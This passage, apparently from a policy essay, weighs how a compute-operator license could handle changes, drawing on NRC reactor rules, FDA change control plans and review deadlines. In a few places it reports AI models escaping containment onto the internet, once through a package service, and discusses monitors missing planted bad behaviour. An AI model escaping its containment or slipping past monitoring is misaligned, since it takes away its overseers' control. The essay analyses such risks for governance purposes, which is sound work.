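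A model can also do better after training if it spends more compute on each problem. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored higher on difficult tests the longer it reasoned. The largest users of this compute may be the developers themselves, running models that may not be public. In August 2026 Anthropic had two unreleased successors to its Mythos 5 model, and its staff used the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A site that runs that model all day may not host any training runs.

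AI capability has also risen quickly on direct tests. The post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of software task AI agents can finish doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, compared with an original estimate of 7 months. The faster rate means about 10-fold growth in a year instead of 3-fold, though the measure covers only coding, which developers concentrate on.

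Compute is still a useful measure because a developer has to reserve chips before a large run starts, and an operator can measure their use without understanding the model. But the safety analysis should give the size of a run in effective compute as well as in FLOP, and the written evaluation should include the developer's estimate of the multiplier that converts one to the other. The estimate will be rough, and a developer near the cap will have an incentive to make it low. As with reactors, the license could treat a new way of calculating the multiplier as a change of method.

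### The triggers that exist

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will. The cluster of 10,000 H100s would exceed this threshold after 29 days at 40 percent of peak. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the duty to notify can arise before training begins, but they do not have to wait for the Commission to respond.

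The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

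The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, with a provider's duties, if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the modification could use up to 10^25 FLOP without exceeding the threshold. If the company does not know the original figure and the model is in the high-impact class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The original developer's further training counts as part of the same model, so a developer cannot use this threshold to decide when its own model has changed enough to need reassessment.

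California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed that much. As under 50.59, the company classifies its own changes, but under SB 53 it also writes the criteria. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

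Companies have set their own numerical triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, and Anthropic required a full assessment at a fourfold increase or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Because these triggers use effective compute, they account for better algorithms, unlike the legal thresholds. All three companies have since rewritten their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is built around risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's board or an outside reviewer must examine these reports in special cases.

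That policy now has a threshold for the pace of progress. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly accounts for the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 9 Anthropic published a document saying that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one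 concerns a model and the other the company's research. A compute license could require the operator or developer to update the safety analysis when such a threshold is met, but the threshold would be a poor test for a single run.

### A voluntary framework and a license in practice

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful AI models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers could ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers could also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Nothing in that section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement"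 for developing or releasing AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

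The center is a progressive think tank and a critic of the president, though it concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. Its description fits OpenAI's case well, because the company held back a finished product until the government agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, described the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warned of gaps if major developers chose not to take part. Both descriptions can be true, because the order created no legal duty to wait but the government used other powers to make companies wait.

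As a model for a compute license, the arrangement lacks the published criteria that let a reactor owner decide which of its own changes need prior approval. Because the framework is unpublished and the test is classified, a cautious AI developer would ask about everything. The order also concerns release, so a developer could start the largest training run in history without having to tell anyone.

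The main proposal in Congress for frontier models would not change that. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The bill would not require the agency to approve the model, or even finish testing it, before release.

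### When the operator cannot see the job

Nearly all of these duties fall on the developer, but a compute license would bind the operator. Warner's package also separates the two: developers would provide their models under one bill, and operators of data centers of 25 megawatts or more would report their water and electricity use under another. Neither bill would require operators to report what their customers compute.

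The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July, comes a little closer. It would require certain companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of compute at market prices. At $2 for an hour on an H100, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7×10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of peak. If the price fell to $1, the threshold would rise to 1.4×10^26 FLOP, so cheaper chips would let larger systems escape the bill. A company is covered only if it runs the system, offers it to others, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only rents out machines would probably fall outside the bill, as would a developer that trained a model and kept it for its own staff.

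Under a compute license, the operator could still check a good deal without seeing the workload. Suppose it rents 5,000 H100s to a developer for 60 days. At peak throughput the chips can perform at most 2.6×10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the 10^26 cap, so no model trained on them from scratch could reach it. But if the developer brings a partly trained model that has already used 9×10^25 FLOP, that model could pass the cap after 23 days. The operator can't learn about the earlier training from its meters. It can tell whether it has opened an internet connection, but not whether the developer has changed its training method.

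The license could make the operator responsible for applying and require the developer to sign a declaration of the model's total compute so far, its training method and the access it will have. The operator would compare the declaration with its own records and refuse the job if they did not match. A developer that didn't want the operator to know its methods could send that part directly to the regulator. Similarly, a reactor fuel company can already submit a proprietary method to the NRC for approval, and each plant owner can then cite that approval instead of defending the method from scratch.

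This makes the operator responsible for facts it cannot verify, and operators would object. Southern California Edison was in a similar position with Mitsubishi's computer model at San Onofre, but Edison could ask for the calculations, while a cloud company has commercial reasons not to ask its customers for theirs. A fair rule would penalize the developer for a false declaration, and the operator only for skipping checks it could have made. Congress would have to give the regulator authority over both companies, even if only one held the license.

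Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, writes that the EU AI Act may apply even to models a company never releases publicly. In the United States, release-based rules are most likely to miss internal models trained on rented machines.

### Every run, or the largest and most novel

If a license required approval for every run, most applications would be for trivial jobs. If the 10,000-chip site gave each experiment 64 chips for a day, it could run about 57,000 experiments a year, each using about 2×10^21 FLOP, less than a 4,000th of the EU's threshold. The same site could complete only two or three runs of 5×10^25 FLOP in a year. A regulator could review those large runs carefully but could not read 57,000 applications, and the operator's staff would soon learn to fill them in without thinking.

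There is a good case for requiring no approval before training. A regulator reviewing an application would see only a compute figure and a description of the method, whereas after training it could test the model itself. An untested model inside working containment has harmed nobody, and holding up a run would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Reviewing methods also means examining unpublished research. Mark and Scher think that rules classifying AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional. A review of training methods would not stop anyone from publishing, so it would probably be easier to defend in court, but developers could argue that it is too similar to classification.

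This argument is strongest for pretraining within the cap. A mandatory test before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the finished model would catch most of what a review before the run could. Testing at release would be too late, because employees may have relied on the model for months by then, as Anthropic's did with the unreleased successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic's risk report describes a review before internal deployment, so at least one company already has such a checkpoint.

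This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the model acts while it trains. Testing the finished model doesn't help if it got onto the internet halfway through the run. The argument also doesn't address theft, since a thief can copy the weights before the developer has evaluated them.

For a run above the cap, the regulator would review whether the site's containment, stop system and protection of the weights are good enough for a model stronger than any the site has held. It would not need to predict what the model could do. The operator could repeat its attack tests before the run. Giving the new model web access halfway through training would be a separate change, because the tests would have assumed an offline run.

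Small experiments would still go unreviewed, and if Tadepalli is right, much of the progress comes from them. Approving them one at a time would not help. An operator could instead report the total compute each developer uses for research. The regulator could then compare totals from one period to the next without reading about any single job.

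## Repeated, linked and urgent changes, and the time a review takes

Like small experiments, other changes can matter more in total than one at a time. Under 50.59, engineers compare each change with the plant as it stands, so a plant could become very different from the one the NRC licensed without any single change needing prior approval.

### Increases that add up

Suppose a company makes ten changes over the years, and each raises the calculated frequency of the same accident by 10 percent, the most the industry's guide normally allows without approval. The accident would then be about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as frequent as at the start. After 25 such changes it would be almost 11 times as frequent. The company would need approval if the accident moved into a more frequent class, but the classes are wide.

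Each increase in dose may use up only a tenth of the gap that remains below the regulatory limit. If D is the starting dose and L the limit, the highest dose after n changes is:

L − (L − D) × 0.9^n

The dose never reaches L this way, but it can come close. If it starts at 50 rem and the limit is 300 rem, ten changes bring it to about 213 rem, more than four times the starting dose. The NRC's fixed guidelines give stronger protection. The guideline for a fuel-handling accident is 75 rem, so a plant at 50 rem can reach it in one change and then needs approval for practically any further increase.

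The starting point moves because the NRC wants engineers to work from accurate information. The NRC's 1999 notice says engineers must judge a change against the existing facility, including changes made since the last update of the safety analysis report, not the facility as first licensed. An engineer who used the original description could miss an interaction with newer equipment.

Some commenters were concerned that a safety improvement could cause a later change to need approval. A plant with a dose of 50 rem may raise it to 60 without approval. If it first installs better filters that cut the dose to 20 rem, it may then add only 28 rem, so a later change that brings the dose to 60 needs approval. A company that plans both changes has a reason to make the harmful one first.

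The NRC had proposed tracking the cumulative effect of changes by requiring each update of the safety analysis report to describe how every change affected the probability and consequences of accidents and the margin of safety. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary, and some feared they would have to quantify effects that their engineers had judged qualitatively. The NRC dropped the proposal, reasoning that the new criteria and the existing duty to update the report were enough.

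That is a fair answer for doses, because each update contains the latest calculated figure and anyone can compare it with the original. It is much weaker for accident frequencies, because if engineers judged each of ten increases too small to discern, there are no figures to add up.

At a growing data center, a series like this might take only a year or two. Fifteen expansions of 5 percent each would take a cluster from 10,000 accelerators to about 20,800. The table shows how many of the fifteen would need approval if the license let the operator add 10 or 25 percent without it.

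| Size that each expansion is compared with | Approvals with a 10 percent allowance | Approvals with a 25 percent allowance |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster as it stands | 0 | 0 |
| The cluster as first licensed | 14 | 11 |
| The last size the regulator approved | 7 | 3 |

*Assumes that each approval covers only the expansion in the application.*

If the baseline moved after every change, the regulator would never review the doubling. If it were fixed at licensing, the regulator would review nearly every delivery of racks once the site had outgrown its allowance. I think the last approved size is the best baseline of the three, because the regulator would review each substantial increase but not every small one.

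The controls need the same treatment. Under reactor guidance, the calculated likelihood of a malfunction can double with each change. If monitoring software misses 2 percent of planted bad behavior and the operator replaces it three times, doubling the miss rate each time, the final version misses 16 percent. The operator should therefore keep both an up-to-date description of the site for its engineers to analyze and a record of the figures the regulator last accepted, for deciding whether a change needs approval.

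### Changes that belong together

Engineers also have to decide whether several alterations make up one change or many. In one of the NRC's 1999 examples, a plant's cooling-water system supplies 400 gallons per minute, of which 100 cool the seals on the reactor coolant pumps and 300 go to heat exchangers that cool the reactor after shutdown. A new type of seal needs 125, so the company plans to cut the flow to the heat exchangers to 275. Neither step makes sense alone, so they count as one change. The company can make it under 50.59 if its analysis shows that 275 is enough.

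Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's February 2000 draft, engineers may evaluate changes together if they are interdependent. This means that one change makes the others necessary, as when a larger pump needs more cooling water, or that the company makes them together to address one design or operational issue. Engineers must evaluate unrelated changes separately, even if the company makes them at the same time.

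In 1999 some commenters wanted a broader test for which changes could be evaluated together. It would also have covered anything planned as part of a single project to improve the plant's performance or safety. This would have let a company put almost any set of changes into one evaluation. The NRC was concerned that the good effects of a combined change might offset the bad ones and lead engineers to conclude that the whole set needed no approval. It thought its new control over methods of evaluation removed much of this risk.

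Suppose a compute operator replaces its H100s with B200s and installs liquid cooling, new firmware and a faster network fabric during the same shutdown. The new chips cannot run the old firmware, so the chips and firmware belong in one evaluation, along with the change to the scheduler's chip-hour limits. The new chips also draw more power, so the cooling belongs in that evaluation if the old system cannot remove the extra heat. The fabric belongs there only if the new chips cannot use the old one. If the operator is replacing the fabric now because the hall is empty, that change needs its own evaluation.

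The operator could still argue that all four alterations address one operational issue, a shortage of training capacity. A compute rule should probably drop that half of the test, because nearly every upgrade would pass it.

Linking can hide a problem if the parts go into service at different times. For example, new firmware might add 10 seconds to the time needed to stop a job, while new fabric saves 15, so together they cut the stop time by 5 seconds. If the fabric arrives six months late, stopping a job takes 10 seconds longer until then, a condition the evaluation did not cover. Operators should have to put linked parts into service together or evaluate each intermediate state.

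Reviewing changes separately can also hide a problem. Suppose a site has four poorly connected blocks of 2,500 H100s, and its safety analysis assumes that nobody can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP there in less than 90 days, even at peak throughput. One team proposes to replace every chip with a B200, which cuts the time on one block from 463 days to 185. Another proposes to join the four blocks, which cuts the time on H100s to 116 days. Either change alone is within the assumption, but with both, the site could finish a run in 46 days. If the teams work one after the other, the second will notice, because it has to start from the site as changed. If they work at the same time from the original site description, neither may notice. The institute's draft tells companies to have a system for identifying interactions between concurrent changes to the same equipment or the same part of the safety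 analysis report.

### Patches that cannot wait

The NRC has two faster routes for urgent license amendments, both in section 50.91 of its regulations. An emergency exists if, without a quick amendment, a plant would have to reduce power, shut down or stay shut down. The agency may then issue the amendment without prior public notice, as long as it involves no significant hazards consideration. In exigent circumstances, there is some time but not enough for the usual 30 days of comment, so the agency shortens the notice period. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC make such amendments effective immediately, according to the NRC's *Monthly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* (2025). The NRC's *generic schedules*, which list its target review times, allow one month for either kind.

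These routes mostly protect the supply of electricity. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (2026), a summary of one batch of proposed amendments, explains that the agency may act before the comment period ends to avoid a possible shutdown or loss of power. A separate provision for immediate danger, section 50.54(x), lets a company depart from its license at once if public health and safety requires it and no permitted action would clearly protect the public as well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and the company reports it to the NRC.

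A compute license would need something like section 50.54(x) for security patches, since a month is too long to leave a known flaw unpatched. Suppose a supplier announces a flaw in the software that separates training jobs from the computers they run on. The operator can stop the affected jobs immediately, and should never need approval to do so. But if the flaw also exposes stored weights, stopping the jobs does not protect them, and the operator has to install the patch within hours. The patch alters software that performs a design function, and it could slow the stop system or break the logs.

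The license could let the operator install the patch first if the operator can undo it, notifies the regulator within a day, and repeats the stop, logging and containment tests before jobs resume. A written evaluation could follow within 30 days, and the regulator could order the operator to undo the patch.

Suppliers often put security fixes and new features in the same release, so an operator that urgently needs a fix may have to accept a change it would otherwise have evaluated first. An operator could also ignore a flaw for months and then claim an emergency. The NRC's regulations address this kind of delay by making a nuclear company explain why it could not avoid the emergency, and the agency can refuse the fast route to a company that caused the emergency by applying late.

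### How long reviews take and what they cost

For most amendments at operating plants, the NRC aims to issue its final safety evaluation within 12 months of confirming that the application is complete. It allows seven months when a plant adopts certain standard changes to technical specifications, and six for a small power increase based on more accurate measurement. President Trump's May 2025 executive order told the agency to replace these targets with fixed deadlines, but the agency has left that to a future rulemaking.

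Reviews seem to be getting faster. The NRC says its 2025 review targets are about 47 percent shorter on average than the previous ones. It has also reported completing more than 700 licensing actions for the 94 operating reactors, 90 percent of them ahead of schedule. Licensing actions include exemptions and other requests as well as amendments, so this is weak evidence about how long a difficult amendment takes.

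The agency is also losing staff. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) shows that the agency hired 72 people and lost 357 from October 2025 through June 2026. The shorter schedules may be hard to keep up if they depend on experienced reviewers.

Applicants pay for the reviews. The NRC billed $213.4 million in fiscal 2025 for licensing reviews, inspections and similar services. It charges roughly $300 an hour for staff time, so a 400-hour review would cost about $120,000. Since October 1, 2026, fixed caps have limited the fees for reviews that end in a safety evaluation.

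For a compute operator, the delay would cost much more than the fee. If 5,000 accelerators rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $240,000 a day, or about $88 million over a 12-month review. The operator could order the accelerators later, but then it would be planning purchases around the regulator's review schedule.

US rules do not require compute operators to report how often they change their sites, but the known cases suggest that they make changes much faster than the NRC works. OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet in July 2026 and again on September 20. Within 11 days of the second escape, the company had added new network blocks and restarted training its most capable models. A cluster of 10,000 B200s could finish three consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP during a regulator's 12-month review of whether to allow the chips. By then, the models described in the application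 would be out of date.

Staffing is the other constraint. Suppose 50 licensed sites each make 20 changes a year that need approval, and each review takes 400 hours. The reviews would take 400,000 hours a year, which would require about 267 reviewers working 1,500 hours each. The NRC expects to use about 2,450 full-time staff in 2026, including inspectors and administrators. A new agency would have to hire its reviewers from the same small group of engineers that AI companies want.

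### Plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI, such as software that reads X-rays. A manufacturer may want to retrain its model every few months, but the FDA's clearance covers a particular version. Since 2023 the agency has developed the "predetermined change control plan", which a manufacturer submits with its application. The plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for making and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorizes it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

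According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), a plan may cover slight changes to the device's intended use, changes to the model through retraining or a different architecture, and new inputs such as images from another maker's scanner. The device must stay safe and effective as measured by specifications set beforehand. The FDA issued draft recommendations in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024.

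A compute operator could use such a plan to move from 10,000 H100s to 10,000 B200s in four stages. The plan would list the permitted firmware and the highest throughput at each stage. Before each stage began work, the operator would have to stop every chip within the license's time limit, account for at least 99 percent of accelerator time in its logs, and repeat the containment tests. If a test failed, that stage would need an ordinary application. The regulator would do most of its work before the operator bought the chips, which would remove most of the idle time.

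The weakness is that the regulator approves a procedure and sees the results only later, as with the NRC's proposal on methods of evaluation. The FDA's guidance calls for sequestered test data, which developers have not used for training or tuning. A compute regulator could keep some attack tests secret so that operators cannot prepare for them. But good tests are hard to specify. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) points out that current FDA guidance does not say how manufacturers should quantify safety and effectiveness over time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) adds that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that grade other models. A compute regulator would face the same gap if an operator used a model to grade its containment tests.

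The FDA's experience is also mostly with simpler software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that most authorized AI devices use fixed algorithms, that the agency had authorized no generative AI devices, and that its review before sale is stronger than its monitoring afterwards. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) is more hopeful and treats the plans as the main way to regulate medical AI that keeps changing after approval. The FDA can also recall a device, and a compute regulator would need an equivalent power, such as ordering a return to the previous stage.

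If plans covered 15 of the 20 yearly changes at each site, and reviewing a site's plan took 1,200 hours a year, the regulator would need about 40 reviewers for the 50 sites' plans and 67 for the remaining applications. Those 40 would have to be good at designing tests, a rarer skill than checking an application against a list. The regulator would also need inspectors to observe some of the tests.

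### Tiers of design detail

Part 52 of the NRC's regulations uses another approach for newer reactors. The NRC can certify a standard design, which companies then use at many sites, and it divides the design information into tiers. Tier 1 holds the most important information, and a company needs both an exemption and an amendment to depart from it. Tier 2 holds the supporting detail, which a company can change by itself after a review much like 50.59. Some Tier 2 information is marked Tier 2*, and changing it requires prior approval whatever the review finds.

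The first reactors built under this system were Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia. In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC acknowledged that some of the Tier 1 changes their owner requested during construction "may not have been important to safety", Power Magazine reports. The agency found that some applicants had put more information into Tier 1 than necessary, so minor changes needed approval. It proposes to let companies depart from some Tier 1 descriptions without an exemption if they meet specified criteria, which it expects to reduce the burden on companies and possible construction delays. The NRC was under orders to find such savings, but it also admitted a fault in its own system.

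A compute license could put the cap on each run, the time limit for stopping a job and the rule against live internet access in Tier 1. Rack layouts, cable routes and most software versions could go in Tier 2, and the firmware that the stop system depends on could go in Tier 2*. If several operators built to one standard design, the regulator would sort the details into tiers once for all of them.

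The sorting could go wrong in the opposite direction from Vogtle's. Before the first escape at OpenAI, in July 2026, a drafter would almost certainly have put the service that supplied software packages to the company's test machines in Tier 2, but the models escaped through that service. The operator's own review of a Tier 2 change might have caught the problem, but only if an engineer had thought of a package service as a possible escape route.

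A compute regulator would therefore need the power to move an item into a higher tier after an incident. Part 52 deliberately makes such moves difficult so that companies can rely on a certified design, and the NRC's proposal would set thresholds for changes that the agency itself demands. These limits protect a company that is partway through building a plant, but they make less sense for settings that an operator can change in an afternoon.

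Tiers need fewer day-to-day reviewers than plans do, because most changes never reach the regulator. But they need a small group of very good engineers at the start, and again whenever a new generation of hardware makes the old sorting obsolete. That might happen once in several decades in reactors, but chip designs change every year or two.

### Deadlines after which a change may proceed

A regulator could also promise an answer by a fixed date and let the operator go ahead if none came. The FDA does this for some drug manufacturing changes. Under 21 CFR 314.70, a company needs prior approval for a major change. For a moderate change, it notifies the FDA and may distribute the drug 30 days later unless the agency objects. The company lists minor changes in an annual report.

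The 2025 executive order directs the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 18 months for a decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on continuing to operate an existing one, with shorter deadlines where appropriate. It does not say that a missed deadline counts as approval.

With a 30-day deadline, a compute operator would know when it could switch on its new chips, and the regulator could spend its time on the few applications that worried it. The risk is that a dangerous change goes ahead because nobody had time to read the application, since operators might submit many at once or write very long ones. A regulator short of time could also reject an application as incomplete on the last day, which would restore the delay. The rule would have to specify when the clock starts and what stops it. The NRC starts the clock only after it has accepted an application for review.

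Deadlines leave the amount of work unchanged but can increase the staff needed, because applications arrive in bunches. If the 50 sites send 250 applications a year, spread evenly, the regulator needs about 67 reviewers. If all 50 sites apply in the month that a new accelerator goes on sale, reading the applications takes 20,000 hours, which requires 160 reviewers to finish within 30 days. With only 67 reviewers, the regulator would let more than half of the applications through unread.

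That might be tolerable for changes that the operator can undo. If a regulator later finds a fault in a chip swap, it can order the operator to switch off the new chips, but it cannot recall weights that a thief has copied or undo what an agent did on the internet. For a change that weakens protection of the weights or opens a network connection during training, the operator should have to wait for an answer, however long the regulator takes.
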